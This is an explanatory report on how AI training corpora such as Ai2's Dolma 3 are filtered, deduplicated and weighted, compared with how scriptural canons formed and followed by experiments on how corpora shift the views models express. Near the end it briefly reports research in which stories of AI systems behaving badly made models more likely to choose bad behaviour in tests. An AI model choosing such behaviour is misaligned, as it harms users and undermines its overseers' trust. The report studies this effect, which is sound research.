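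The decision to build an English corpus excluded far more writing than the 2.4 percent that the table attributes to the language filter. More than half of Common Crawl is in languages other than English, so the earlier filters must already have removed most of that text. *Olmo 3* notes that the order of the filters affects how many removals are attributed to each one, but not which documents survive.

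### Removing copies

Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, and sites copy from one another. Ai2 first removed exact duplicates, keeping one arbitrary copy of each document, which reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

It then looked for documents that were nearly the same. To measure this, it listed every sequence of five tokens in each document and compared the lists. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

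$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Ai2 was looking for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8, but it could not compare every possible pair among billions of documents. It used a shortcut known as MinHash, which gives each document 286 numerical fingerprints. Two documents have the same fingerprint in any one position with probability $J$. The program divides the fingerprints into 26 groups of 11 and picks out a pair only if all 11 match in at least one group. The probability of that is

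$$1 - (1 - J^{11})^{26},$$

which is about 90 percent for documents with a similarity of 0.8 and about 1 percent for documents with a similarity of 0.5. Ai2 checked the candidates more closely and, from each set of near-copies, kept the version that Common Crawl had collected last. If a website had made small changes to a page over the years, the corpus would normally contain only the latest wording.

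A final pass over the remaining 9.8 billion documents removed long passages that recurred across them, such as standard headers and footers. It cut the text by 14 percent but left 9.7 billion documents.

When Ai2 removed duplicate documents, it also knowingly discarded evidence of which pages people had found worth copying. Historians use this kind of evidence when they study ancient books. *Olmo 3* cites research that treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. Ai2 removed the duplicates so that it could later repeat the documents its own classifier preferred.

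Removing copies can shrink a corpus more than any judgement about quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus built from 71 collections in Portugal's web archive. Filtering rules left 731 million documents, and removing copies within each collection reduced them to 148 million. Removing the overlap between collections then cut the text from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion. The developers also tried a quality classifier on a test collection and found it made almost no difference.

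### Examples of good text

Ai2 used a quality classifier on the remaining pages, built with fastText, a simple program for sorting text into categories. The program represents words as lists of numbers, averages the lists for a document, and converts the average into a probability that the document belongs with a set of "good" examples. It can pick up vocabulary and phrasing, but it cannot check whether a page is true or well argued.

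The most consequential human decision is therefore the choice of examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training corpora, gave its classifier 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and replies. The other half were questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with the answer that had the most votes. The bad examples were random web documents. Ai2 adapted this recipe, adding two collections of conversations with chatbots to the good examples.

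*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the original good examples are mostly instructions and answers rather than prose from books or encyclopedias. A page should therefore score well if it sounds like a helpful reply to a question. Many of the examples came from chatbots, so the style of existing models also influences which human writing the next model is trained on.

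Researchers have found several ways in which such classifiers go wrong:

- Random web pages are not all bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at documents to which a classifier of this type gave a zero percent chance of being good. Many were well written and informative, and resembled the decent pages among the bad examples.
- A classifier can respond to something other than quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that was biased by the length of documents. The bias disappeared only when the researchers used shorter bad examples to match the good ones.
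- A high accuracy score can hide complete failure. The developers of an Arabic corpus, described in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), compared three classifiers with the judgements of human annotators. Two had high accuracy on one set of pages without correctly identifying a single good one. If 95 pages in 100 are poor, a program that rejects everything is right 95 percent of the time. The third classifier did much better, though on a balanced test of only 52 examples.

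People can label the examples, as they did for the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025), but it is cheaper to have another language model do it. The developers of the English and French models in *Gaperon* (2025) trained a classifier on a language model's ratings of documents as low, medium or high quality. The classifier agreed with 1,930 of the 2,493 high ratings in the test set, or 77 percent. This figure measures agreement with another machine, not with a human reader. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a Chinese and English model whose developers cleaned most of their corpus with fixed rules to avoid bias from models. But fixed rules have biases too, as the five-sentence rule shows.

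Developers also disagree about how much text a classifier should remove. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removed about 3 percent of an English corpus. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that Ai2's previous model, OLMo 2, used a web corpus that kept only the top 10 percent of the documents its developers had scored.

### Votes on Reddit

Reddit users have influenced training corpora since at least 2019, when OpenAI introduced GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the model on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. OpenAI chose pages that were linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, the points a post gains from other users' votes. The votes suggested that other people had found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny", according to OpenAI's explanation, reproduced on a GitHub page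 titled *gpt 2*. OpenAI expected this method to produce better text than Common Crawl.

A page needed only three points to get into WebText, so a handful of voters could put it there. They were voting for what they enjoyed or found useful, and had no reason to think they were choosing training text for a model.

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply, so it trained a classifier to find Common Crawl pages that resembled a set of examples including WebText. Dolma 3's developers also used Reddit votes indirectly. Votes on the Explain Like I'm Five forum helped determine which answers served as good examples, and a classifier trained on those examples then scored billions of pages that no Reddit user had voted on.

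### Weighting what remains

Ai2 first sorted the pages into 24 topics, including religion, politics and health, using a classifier that was right about three times in four on a set of 20,000 labelled documents. Within each topic, it then ranked the pages by quality, discarded the lowest 40 percent and repeated the best ones, rather than simply keeping every page above a certain score.

The number of copies depends on a page's position in the ranking, $x$, which runs from 0 for the worst page in a topic to 1 for the best. Ai2 used the formula

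$$f(x) = C\,(x - 0.4)^{p}\, e^{\lambda (x - 0.4)} \quad \text{for } x \geq 0.4,$$

with no copies at all below 0.4. It chose $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ separately for each topic to meet two conditions. The average of $f$ had to produce the right amount of text, so a topic with 100 billion tokens that needed to supply 150 billion would have an average of 1.5. And the top 5 percent of a topic could appear no more than seven times on average. In tests with small models, this worked better than keeping only the top 5, 10, 30 or 50 percent of pages.

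Ai2 ranked each topic separately, so a sermon was compared with other religious pages and not with programming tutorials. This partly protects subjects whose best pages sound nothing like a chatbot's reply. Ai2 decided separately how much text to include from each topic, relying on experiments.

Ai2 trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well they predicted the correct answers to test questions. It used the results to estimate how any other mixture would perform, and searched for the one with the best average. The outcome depends on what is in the tests. When Ai2 optimised for mathematics, code or general questions alone, it got a different mixture each time. Ai2 had given priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the mixture it chose contained much more science and software than the web does. Results got slightly worse on 13 of the 54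 tests.

The table shows how much text was available from each source, and how much Ai2 used:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
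| Papers with mathematical notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The mixture repeats code and mathematics pages, so it contains about three times as much code as Ai2 had and more than four times as much text from the mathematics pages. Only 3.15 billion of the original 252.6 billion web documents, about one in eighty, contributed any text. That ratio overstates how selective Ai2 was, because many of the missing documents were copies of something it had kept.

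Anyone who wants different proportions can start from Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, which provides the web pages and PDFs before weighting, sorted by topic, along with links to the other sources.

### Exclusion by licence

Developers also leave out text they would otherwise want. Most writing on the web is under copyright, and developers disagree about whether they may train on it without permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues avoided the problem in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) by collecting only text in the public domain or under an open licence. They found eight terabytes of it, from thirty sources such as research papers, old books, government documents and code. The models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, whose training data included unlicensed text.

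Choosing texts by licence changes the mix of subjects in a corpus. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers accepted a small corpus, about 20 billion tokens, so that they could document where it came from. Legal and legislative texts make up 24 percent of it, a proportion few people would choose for its own sake. The share is that high largely because a big collection of these texts is in the public domain.

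Most of the rest comes from a collection of web pages released under an open licence. A licence for a collection does not necessarily cover the pages in it, whose authors may never have agreed to license them. The same is true of the open licence under which Ai2 distributes Dolma 3.

Licences can also restrict machine-written text. For a later stage of training, Ai2 wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of mathematics pages that other researchers had rewritten with a Llama model. Meta's licence would have required Ai2 to put "Llama" in the name of its model. Ai2 therefore rewrote the same pages with a different model, Qwen3, and got slightly better results on two mathematics tests.

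### Exclusion by subject

Ai2's blocklist for adult sites is a simple way to exclude pages by subject. It checks only web addresses, so an adult page with an innocuous address gets through.

Ai2 took more care over personal information in its academic PDFs. It had collected 238 million files, following websites' instructions to crawlers and avoiding paywalled content. Ai2 asked whether each type of document was "intended for public dissemination", because a conference paper and a bank statement may both contain someone's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for strangers to read. Human annotators helped to decide which types met this test, and language models applied the rule to the files. This removed 4.9 percent of the documents left after the earlier steps.

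Other developers exclude text because of what a model might do with it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, for which the developers used a classifier to detect "sensitive content" in English and Chinese web pages. What such a filter removes depends on what its makers regard as sensitive, which can range from instructions for violence to political criticism.

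For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents that might help someone develop a biological weapon, then trained models from scratch on the rest. They flagged documents that contained terms from a technical list. In one version, they removed every flagged document. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay, since doctors and historians use many of the same terms. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the resulting models had much less knowledge of biological weapons.

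In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss and said in the model card that it had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI did not publish the corpus, so outsiders cannot tell how much legitimate biology the filter also removed.

### Deletion after a lawsuit

In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for copying their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper.

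Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Anthropic's models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use under American copyright law. Scanning books the company had bought was also fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

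The settlement made Anthropic pay for how it had obtained the books, but did not require it to destroy or retrain any model. Deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The settlement also does not stop Anthropic from buying and scanning printed copies of the same books for future corpora.

### What developers disclose

We know these details about Anthropic's books because a court required the company to disclose them. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues observed in *Dolma*, a paper on an earlier Ai2 corpus, that developers of commercial models rarely give details of their data. They have some reason not to, since a description could help competitors and give copyright owners grounds to sue.

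System cards, which companies publish with new models mainly to report safety tests, usually describe the corpus in a paragraph. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public web pages, private data from other companies, work by contractors, conversations from users who agreed to their use in training, and text that Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has a similar but shorter list. Neither card gives the number of tokens, the share of each source, or the examples of good text used to train a quality classifier.

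Some smaller developers disclose more. The *Index SLM Technical Report*, for example, gives a total of 2.8 trillion tokens, a four-to-five ratio of Chinese to English, and a 6 percent share for code. This is still far less detailed than Ai2's account, but it shows which languages the developers favoured.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released earlier. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets, describe their web crawlers and list the domains from which they took the most text. They do not have to list individual works or explain how they decided which pages were good.

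Developers can also state the total amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range, from one billion to ten trillion tokens, would include both Dolma 3 Mix and the Manacá corpus, even though Dolma 3 Mix is almost three hundred times larger.

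## Which canon process corpus decisions resemble

Ai2 has described how it made Dolma 3 in enough detail to compare the process with the histories of the three scriptures. Choosing a corpus might resemble how Uthman fixed the Quran by decree, or how most of the New Testament became canon through use. A corpus might also be something different that nobody treats as a canon.

Scholars have compared training corpora with archives, and language models with markets and libraries, but none seems to have compared the choice of a corpus with the history of a particular scripture. This section therefore builds the cases for decree and for use from published work on related questions, while the comparison with an archive comes from existing scholarship.

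In the popular essay *Bible 1.0*, Mansfield (2025) calls the Bible an early large language model, likens churches to data centres, and says that AI companies' debates about safeguards echo older debates about heresy. He gives no evidence about how clergy or companies selected their texts, so his essay shows only that people compare AI with scripture.

### The case for decree

Small groups of people choose training corpora, and they work faster than those who settled any scriptural canon. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues warn in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (2024) that "a small set of people" is making consequential choices about training text. One corpus they discuss is the Pile, which a volunteer group assembled in 2020. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the group picked the Pile's 22 sources by hand and left out some candidates as too toxic or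 explicit.

A developer's choice of corpus affects everyone who uses the model. Uthman's official copies of the Quran differed because his scribes made mistakes, but a company can copy a finished model exactly. Users can paste a missing text into a conversation, but they cannot change what the model learned in pretraining. The people who wrote the web pages have no more say than users do, because developers collect most web-scale corpora without asking for consent.

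As with scripture, the best way to tell decree from use is to look at what happens to minority writing. Google's C4 corpus is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot of the web. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". Desai and colleagues cite a later investigation, which found that the list did a poor job of removing harmful language and removed a disproportionate share of pages that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American or Hispanic-aligned English. Those pages disappeared in one step rather than slowly going out of use, and their writers had no part in making the rule, as we would expect from a decree.

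Larger groups have sometimes made these decisions. More than a thousand researchers from sixty countries took part in BigScience, the project that built the ROOTS corpus in 59 languages. But they were still specialists deciding for everyone else, so the process was closer to a church council than to a congregation gradually forming its reading habits.

Developers do not suppress the alternatives, which is a bigger problem for the decree account. Unlike Uthman, who fixed a text for all Muslims, a developer fixes a corpus only for its own models. Anyone who dislikes Dolma 3 and can afford the computing may train a model on something else, such as the openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1*.

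### The case for use

Developers write relatively little of their training text. They select most of it from pages that millions of people wrote for their own reasons. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a language model is best understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, as they do with print or internet search. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

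Two of the same authors, Farrell and Shalizi, develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). They describe language models as creating social relations between users and the people who wrote the training text. They add that researchers with enough access to the model and the corpus can trace some of the model's output to particular documents.

Widely shared opinions also influence a model more than opinions that appear only once in its corpus. Removing duplicate pages weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it, because people express the same opinion in different words. Farrell and colleagues point out that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data. Roughly similarly, the books that many early Christians quoted had the safest place in the canon.

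Corpora themselves can become standard through use. Desai and colleagues give the example of BookCorpus, which academic researchers built for a system that compared sentences. Google's researchers reused it to train BERT, an influential language model, and the developers of several later models also used it. Critics then found problematic content and probable copyright violations in BookCorpus. Its creators no longer distribute it, but versions are still available elsewhere. The Pile was taken off the web after a copyright complaint, but developers still use it widely. No authority had declared either collection standard, and withdrawing them did not end their use, just as Syriac scribes went on copying the Diatessaron after bishops had replaced it.

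Use explains well where the text comes from and how habits spread among developers, but it explains the final selection less well. For example, Reddit users' votes determined the pages in GPT-2's corpus, but only because OpenAI had decided to select pages by votes.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* is compatible with both canon formation by use and canon formation by decree, because it compares models with both markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up the decisions of many buyers and sellers, as a canon formed by use sums up the decisions of many readers. A bureaucracy sorts people into categories that officials have designed, which is closer to decree. The paper also warns that a few companies own the models and may keep most of the benefits.

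### A corpus as an archive

Aleida Assmann's *Canon and Archive* distinguishes two ways a society remembers its past. A canon consists of a few works that people continually teach, perform and reinterpret, like the prestigious objects that a museum keeps on display in its galleries. An archive is like the museum's storerooms, which hold many more objects that it preserves but does not display.

For Assmann, a canon has three qualities: selection, value and duration. Developers select their corpora. They also value pages, but only as training material, and a high classifier score doesn't lead anyone to revere a page. Duration is largely missing. Assmann says that a canon "is not built up anew by every generation", whereas developers often assemble a new corpus for a new model.

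A corpus such as Dolma 3 also contains contradictory texts, which might include a sermon, an atheist's reply and a historian's account of their quarrel. Nobody needs to reconcile these texts, because none is treated as authoritative. Religious canons contain contradictions as well, but believers have to resolve them, as the rabbis did with Ezekiel and the Torah, because both were supposed to be holy.

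Davies, writing about ancient books, offers a thought experiment that supports this view. Suppose we found a second-century church library containing the books of Moses, some of Paul's letters, Enoch, and the letters of Ignatius, an early bishop. We could not tell from the collection which of them the church treated as canonical. Likewise, a developer's decision to include a document in a corpus does not show that the document has authority.

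Desai and colleagues make the fullest published case for comparing corpora to archives. They call corpora "informal archives" because corpora and archives both gather varied material that people use to produce knowledge, and give power to whoever selects it. They compare filtering with appraisal, an archivist's judgement about which documents are worth preserving.

They acknowledge that the likeness is imperfect. Archivists record where documents came from and try to keep them in their original order, while most corpora include little or no such information. Another difference follows from Assmann's account. She describes archived knowledge as inert until a scholar or artist interprets it, but in pretraining every document in the corpus can affect the model, whether or not a person ever reads it.

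Developers repeat the pages they prefer in training data, which archivists have no reason to do. Canons are a closer parallel because their texts are often ranked. Davies notes that Greeks placed Homer above Herodotus and Thucydides, and that Jews gave the Torah more authority than the other books of the Bible.

Calling a corpus an archive does not make its selection neutral either. Assmann distinguishes historical archives, which keep old documents for scholars, from political archives, which help rulers govern. Her examples of political archives include the files of the Inquisition and of the East German secret police. A company's unpublished corpus is more like a political archive in that the company assembles it for its own present purposes. Assmann adds that archives exclude people by class, race and gender.

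### Written rules for a model's behaviour

If a corpus is an archive, the closest thing to a canon in AI development is the document some companies write to specify how a model should behave. This comparison is also this report's own.

In 2022, Anthropic described one way of using such a document, called Constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of principles. It then judges which of two replies follows the principles better, and the developer uses those judgements in further training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude and said it treated the document as the final authority on how it wanted Claude to behave. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI sets out which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, and puts its own rules before those of the businesses and individuals who use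 the model.

These documents are normative in Halbertal's sense, because the companies expect their models to follow them. Someone also has to apply them to situations their writers did not foresee. OpenAI has trained some models to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before answering, which somewhat resembles the "exegetical ingenuity" that Smith describes in interpreters of scripture.

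In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi think that organisations could use language models as "ideological oracles", which explain how official goals apply to particular cases. For example, a model could explain what China's national economic strategy means for manufacturers of ball bearings, even if no senior official had ever written about them. They also note that Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and they expect that constitutional methods could make such training more effective. A developer can therefore exclude a subject from a model's answers even if the corpus still contains plenty of text about it.

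Behaviour specifications resemble decrees more closely than corpora do. A company's employees write the rules, training puts them into effect, and the company can test whether its models comply. The specifications are less like a closed scriptural canon, because the companies expect to keep revising them. Halbertal would class them with legislation, which remains open to revision, and the name "constitution" also comes from law.

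The corpus still matters when a model has a specification. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to pretraining affected a model's behaviour even though the post-training was identical. A company that publishes its rules but not its corpus tells readers how it wants the model to behave, but much less about what the model learned in pretraining.

### The five questions

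The table applies the five questions of comparison to the three scriptures and to Dolma 3 Mix.

| | Hebrew Bible | New Testament | Uthman's Quran | Dolma 3 Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Scribes and teachers over centuries, with no known council | Churches over centuries; bishops later issued lists | A caliph and a small commission | A research institute's staff, partly using earlier projects' filters |
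| By what criterion? | Inspiration, according to the rabbis; in practice, largely inherited use | Apostolic origin, orthodoxy and wide use | One agreed wording, based on Zayd's earlier copy | Results on tests, and likeness to examples of good text |
| What happened to the writings left outside? | Rabbis stopped copying most of them; Christians kept some | Some became reading for beginners; bishops condemned or replaced others | Uthman ordered them burned | Most stay wherever they were on the web |
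| How did anyone enforce the decision? | Teaching, and threats about the next life | Bishops' letters, removal of some copies, later an anathema | Official copies and destruction of others | No enforcement beyond Ai2's own models |
| Could later generations revise it? | Proposals to withdraw books failed | Most churches kept the 27 books; some have other lists | The wording stayed; scholars later narrowed the readings | Ai2 can replace it, and others can reweight the pool |

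The first row favours decree. Like Uthman's commission, Ai2's staff were a small group that completed a defined task. They borrowed methods from other projects, but Uthman's commission also started from an existing copy.

Dolma 3 differs from all three scriptures in its selection criterion. Jews and Christians asked whether a book was inspired or went back to an apostle, and Muslims wanted the words that Muhammad had recited. The origin of the text mattered in each case. Ai2 mostly asked whether small models trained on a given mixture did better on tests, and a page could improve those results regardless of who wrote it, even if the author was wrong.

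Documents left out of a training corpus are treated most like the books the rabbis excluded, which they neglected more than they destroyed. The comparison with any canon is weakest on enforcement and revision. Other developers may ignore Dolma 3 and Ai2 can abandon it, whereas rejecting a scriptural canon could bring a charge of heresy.

We can therefore fairly describe Ai2's decision as a decree, although most of the material came to exist through use. Dolma 3 is still not a canon, because no community treats its contents as authoritative. "Archive" is a better word for it, although pretraining actively uses everything in it.

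### Excluded text still exists

The most obvious objection to comparing corpus selection with Uthman's order to burn other Quranic manuscripts is that leaving a page out of a corpus doesn't destroy it. Its author can keep it online, readers can find it, and many chatbots can now search the web for pages that were never in their corpora.

Assmann distinguishes active forgetting, such as destruction and censorship, from passive forgetting, in which people neglect or abandon things that still exist. Uthman's order was active forgetting, while leaving a web page out of a corpus is at most passive, so the objection rules out a close parallel between the two.

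A canon affects which texts people regularly read, whether or not the other texts survive. Ben Sira's book, for example, survived its exclusion from the rabbis' list. A training corpus may have a similar effect, even if the pages it leaves out still exist. If many people begin to ask a chatbot questions that they once took to a library or a search engine, pages that contributed nothing to the model may reach fewer readers. Yasseri (2025) argues that language models could in this way standardise a society's collective memory and make it less diverse. How large this effect is is a separate question.

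Inclusion can also help a page survive. Web pages change and disappear, and Desai and colleagues point out that a corpus may end up with the only preserved version of one. Developers have copied C4 so many times that its pages from April 2019 are unlikely to be lost. Copying preserved ancient books in much the same way. However, a corpus is a poor replacement for a web archive because it usually keeps the words and drops the images and layout.

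### Filters that intend no doctrine

Another objection is that a quality classifier has no beliefs to impose. Its builders usually want a model that performs well on tests, and they probably don't think of themselves as making doctrine.

This is true of most quality filtering, but it does not clearly distinguish filtering from the way canons formed. Tov thinks the Hebrew text became uniform largely by accident, and Davies says that canonizing is "not an entirely conscious process at all stages". Even Uthman was reportedly trying to end a quarrel over wording, not to settle a point of theology.

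Small technical choices can also add up to an effect that nobody chose. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) argues that pretraining text has gradually given models less practice at working out how a document is organised. It attributes this to a series of minor steps, including a filter that removed certain lines, a default setting in a program, and the quiet removal of a set of books. Each step improved the metric developers were tracking, but no one was measuring the loss of practice.

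*AI as social technology* takes an older example from the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century grain traders in Chicago introduced standard grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The grades made trade easier for everyone. But the owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole lot at the higher grade. Farmers believed the owners were cheating them but found it hard to organise against rules that looked purely technical.

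A quality score for web pages may work in a similar way. Desai and colleagues report that some common filters, which favour text resembling Wikipedia and similar sources, systematically remove writing by people from "poorer, less educated, rural areas". The filters' makers may not have intended this, but someone chose the examples of good writing, and those examples favoured some writers over others.

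Whether an exclusion resembles a decree still depends partly on intention. Uthman knew that he was excluding other companions' copies. C4's developers knew they were excluding pages with certain words, but probably not that these pages included so much African American English. Excluding a dialect by mistake is more like scribes neglecting a book than a ruler banning it. The same corpus can also contain deliberate exclusions. When developers remove text about biological weapons, or text they consider politically sensitive, they know what they are excluding, so the comparison with a decree is much stronger.

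### What disclosure could settle

Much of the disagreement between decree and use is about how far developers change the balance of what people have written, which they could measure. Suppose that a dialect, region or religious viewpoint accounts for a share $a$ of the text a developer started with, and a share $b$ of the finished corpus. The ratio

$$r = \frac{b}{a}$$

is 1 if the selection left that share unchanged. If $r$ is close to 1 for most groups, the corpus mainly records what people put on the web. If it is far from 1, the developer's selection had a large effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

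Ai2's figures allow this calculation by type of source. Computer code made up about 1.5 percent of the available text and 6.9 percent of the finished mixture, so $r$ is about 4.7. For ordinary web pages, it is about 0.87. These ratios leave out the effect of the earlier filters, because the available text had already passed through them. They also don't show whose writing Ai2 kept. To measure that, a developer would need to take random samples before and after each filter and classify them by dialect, place or viewpoint. The labels would contain errors, but they would be far more informative than a list of sources.

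Readers could not tell from numbers alone whether an exclusion was deliberate. Desai and colleagues ask developers to document why and how they chose, appraised and excluded text, and argue that this is useful even when developers cannot share the text. The most valuable records would be the examples of good and bad writing, the word lists, the rejected alternatives, and the names of the people who made the final choices. Archivists consult the groups that offensive documents describe, and sometimes add an explanation to a document instead of removing it. Developers who did something similar could record what those groups said.

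Outsiders need to be able to check what a corpus contains. The builders of ROOTS released a tool that lets anyone search the corpus for a phrase. With a similar tool, speakers of a minority language could see whether a developer had included their writing, and researchers could test claims about exclusion without relying on the developer's summary.

If a company keeps using the same examples of good text for many years, one team's choice could become a standard that later teams follow out of habit. That would be formation by use among developers, even if the first choice had been more like a decree. Comparing successive releases would help show whether this has happened, but the companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish enough to tell.

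If developers disclosed the records of their filters, we could tell whether use or decree better describes a particular corpus, and the answer might differ from one filter to the next. To show that a corpus is a canon, we would need evidence that people had begun to treat its texts as authoritative, which those records cannot provide.

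## Whether corpus selection narrows the range of views a model expresses

Historians can't compare Judaism or Christianity with a version in which the canon stayed open to see whether closing it made doctrine more uniform. But researchers can train copies of one language model on different text and compare their answers.

Most of these experiments measure whether a model's answers shifted, which is not the same as whether they narrowed. Suppose a model answers the same question many times and gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$. One measure of its range is the effective number of answers:

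$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

If a model answers yes half the time and no half the time, $N$ is 2. If it gives either answer nine times in ten, $N$ is about 1.4. Training that switched a model from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no would therefore reverse the view it usually expresses without narrowing its range of views.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

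Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both models are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers continued each model's pretraining on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit posts. Then they gave the models the political compass test, which turns responses to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

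The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-wing Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

The experiment shows that a corpus can change the political views a model expresses, but not that it narrows their range. The compass score adds up answers, so a model that gives strong answers on both sides can get the same score as one that gives mild answers throughout. Critics also say that the test's statements are vague and that its scoring favours libertarian positions.

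### Text scripted by a government

A more recent experiment used a larger model and government-written text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the state, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages. Every version then had the same kind of post-training, in English.

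After Llama 2 was trained on only 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two training sets also made its answers more favourable, but by less, so part of the effect came from training on more Chinese text. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, which probably made it easier to influence.

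Ordinary corpora already contain text from state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, shared long passages with such media. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of them. In some smaller languages, state media takes up far more of the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts its share at up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur.

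This makes it harder to distinguish use from decree. A phrase that appears on thousands of unofficial sites seems to have spread through use, but a government may have ordered newspapers to print it and censored the replies. If so, a developer who collects those pages passes on the government's selection.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared Chinese and English answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language also tended to be more favourable to its government where the press was less free. This cross-country result is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can express a wide range of views overall while people who use it in one language see only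 part of that range.

### Leaving out a subject or a century

*Deep Ignorance* tested the effect of removing text about biological weapons from training data. It is one of the cleaner tests of exclusion because its models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, differed only in what the developers had filtered out. Removing the text did not make the models worse at unrelated subjects. But the experiment tested what the models knew rather than what opinions they expressed.

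*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which comes closer to measuring opinions, varied how much text about AI went into pretraining, again with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Extra stories about AI systems behaving badly made the models more likely to choose bad behaviour in tests. Extra stories about well-behaved systems cut the rate of such choices from 45 percent to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Filtering out the existing discussion of AI as well gave only marginal gains, so in this case adding text mattered more than removing it.

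Models trained only on old books are the extreme case of selection. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of historical text and limited its post-training examples to words found in the historical sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained only on pre-modern Chinese works, which reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. Selection this severe can confine a model to the outlook of its sources. Filtering the modern web is much milder, because most opinions survive somewhere in the remaining pages.

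### Whose writing the filters remove

The earlier finding that quality filters disfavour writing from poorer and more rural areas comes from a study of American high school newspapers. The study used a copy of the classifier used for GPT-3. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says this classifier's examples of good writing came from Wikipedia, books and newswire.

*AboutMe* (2024) extended this research to the web by studying pages where people describe themselves. It found that quality filters favour certain topics, and therefore people whose work involves them. Programs that identify English also treated English-language sites differently depending on where their owners lived.

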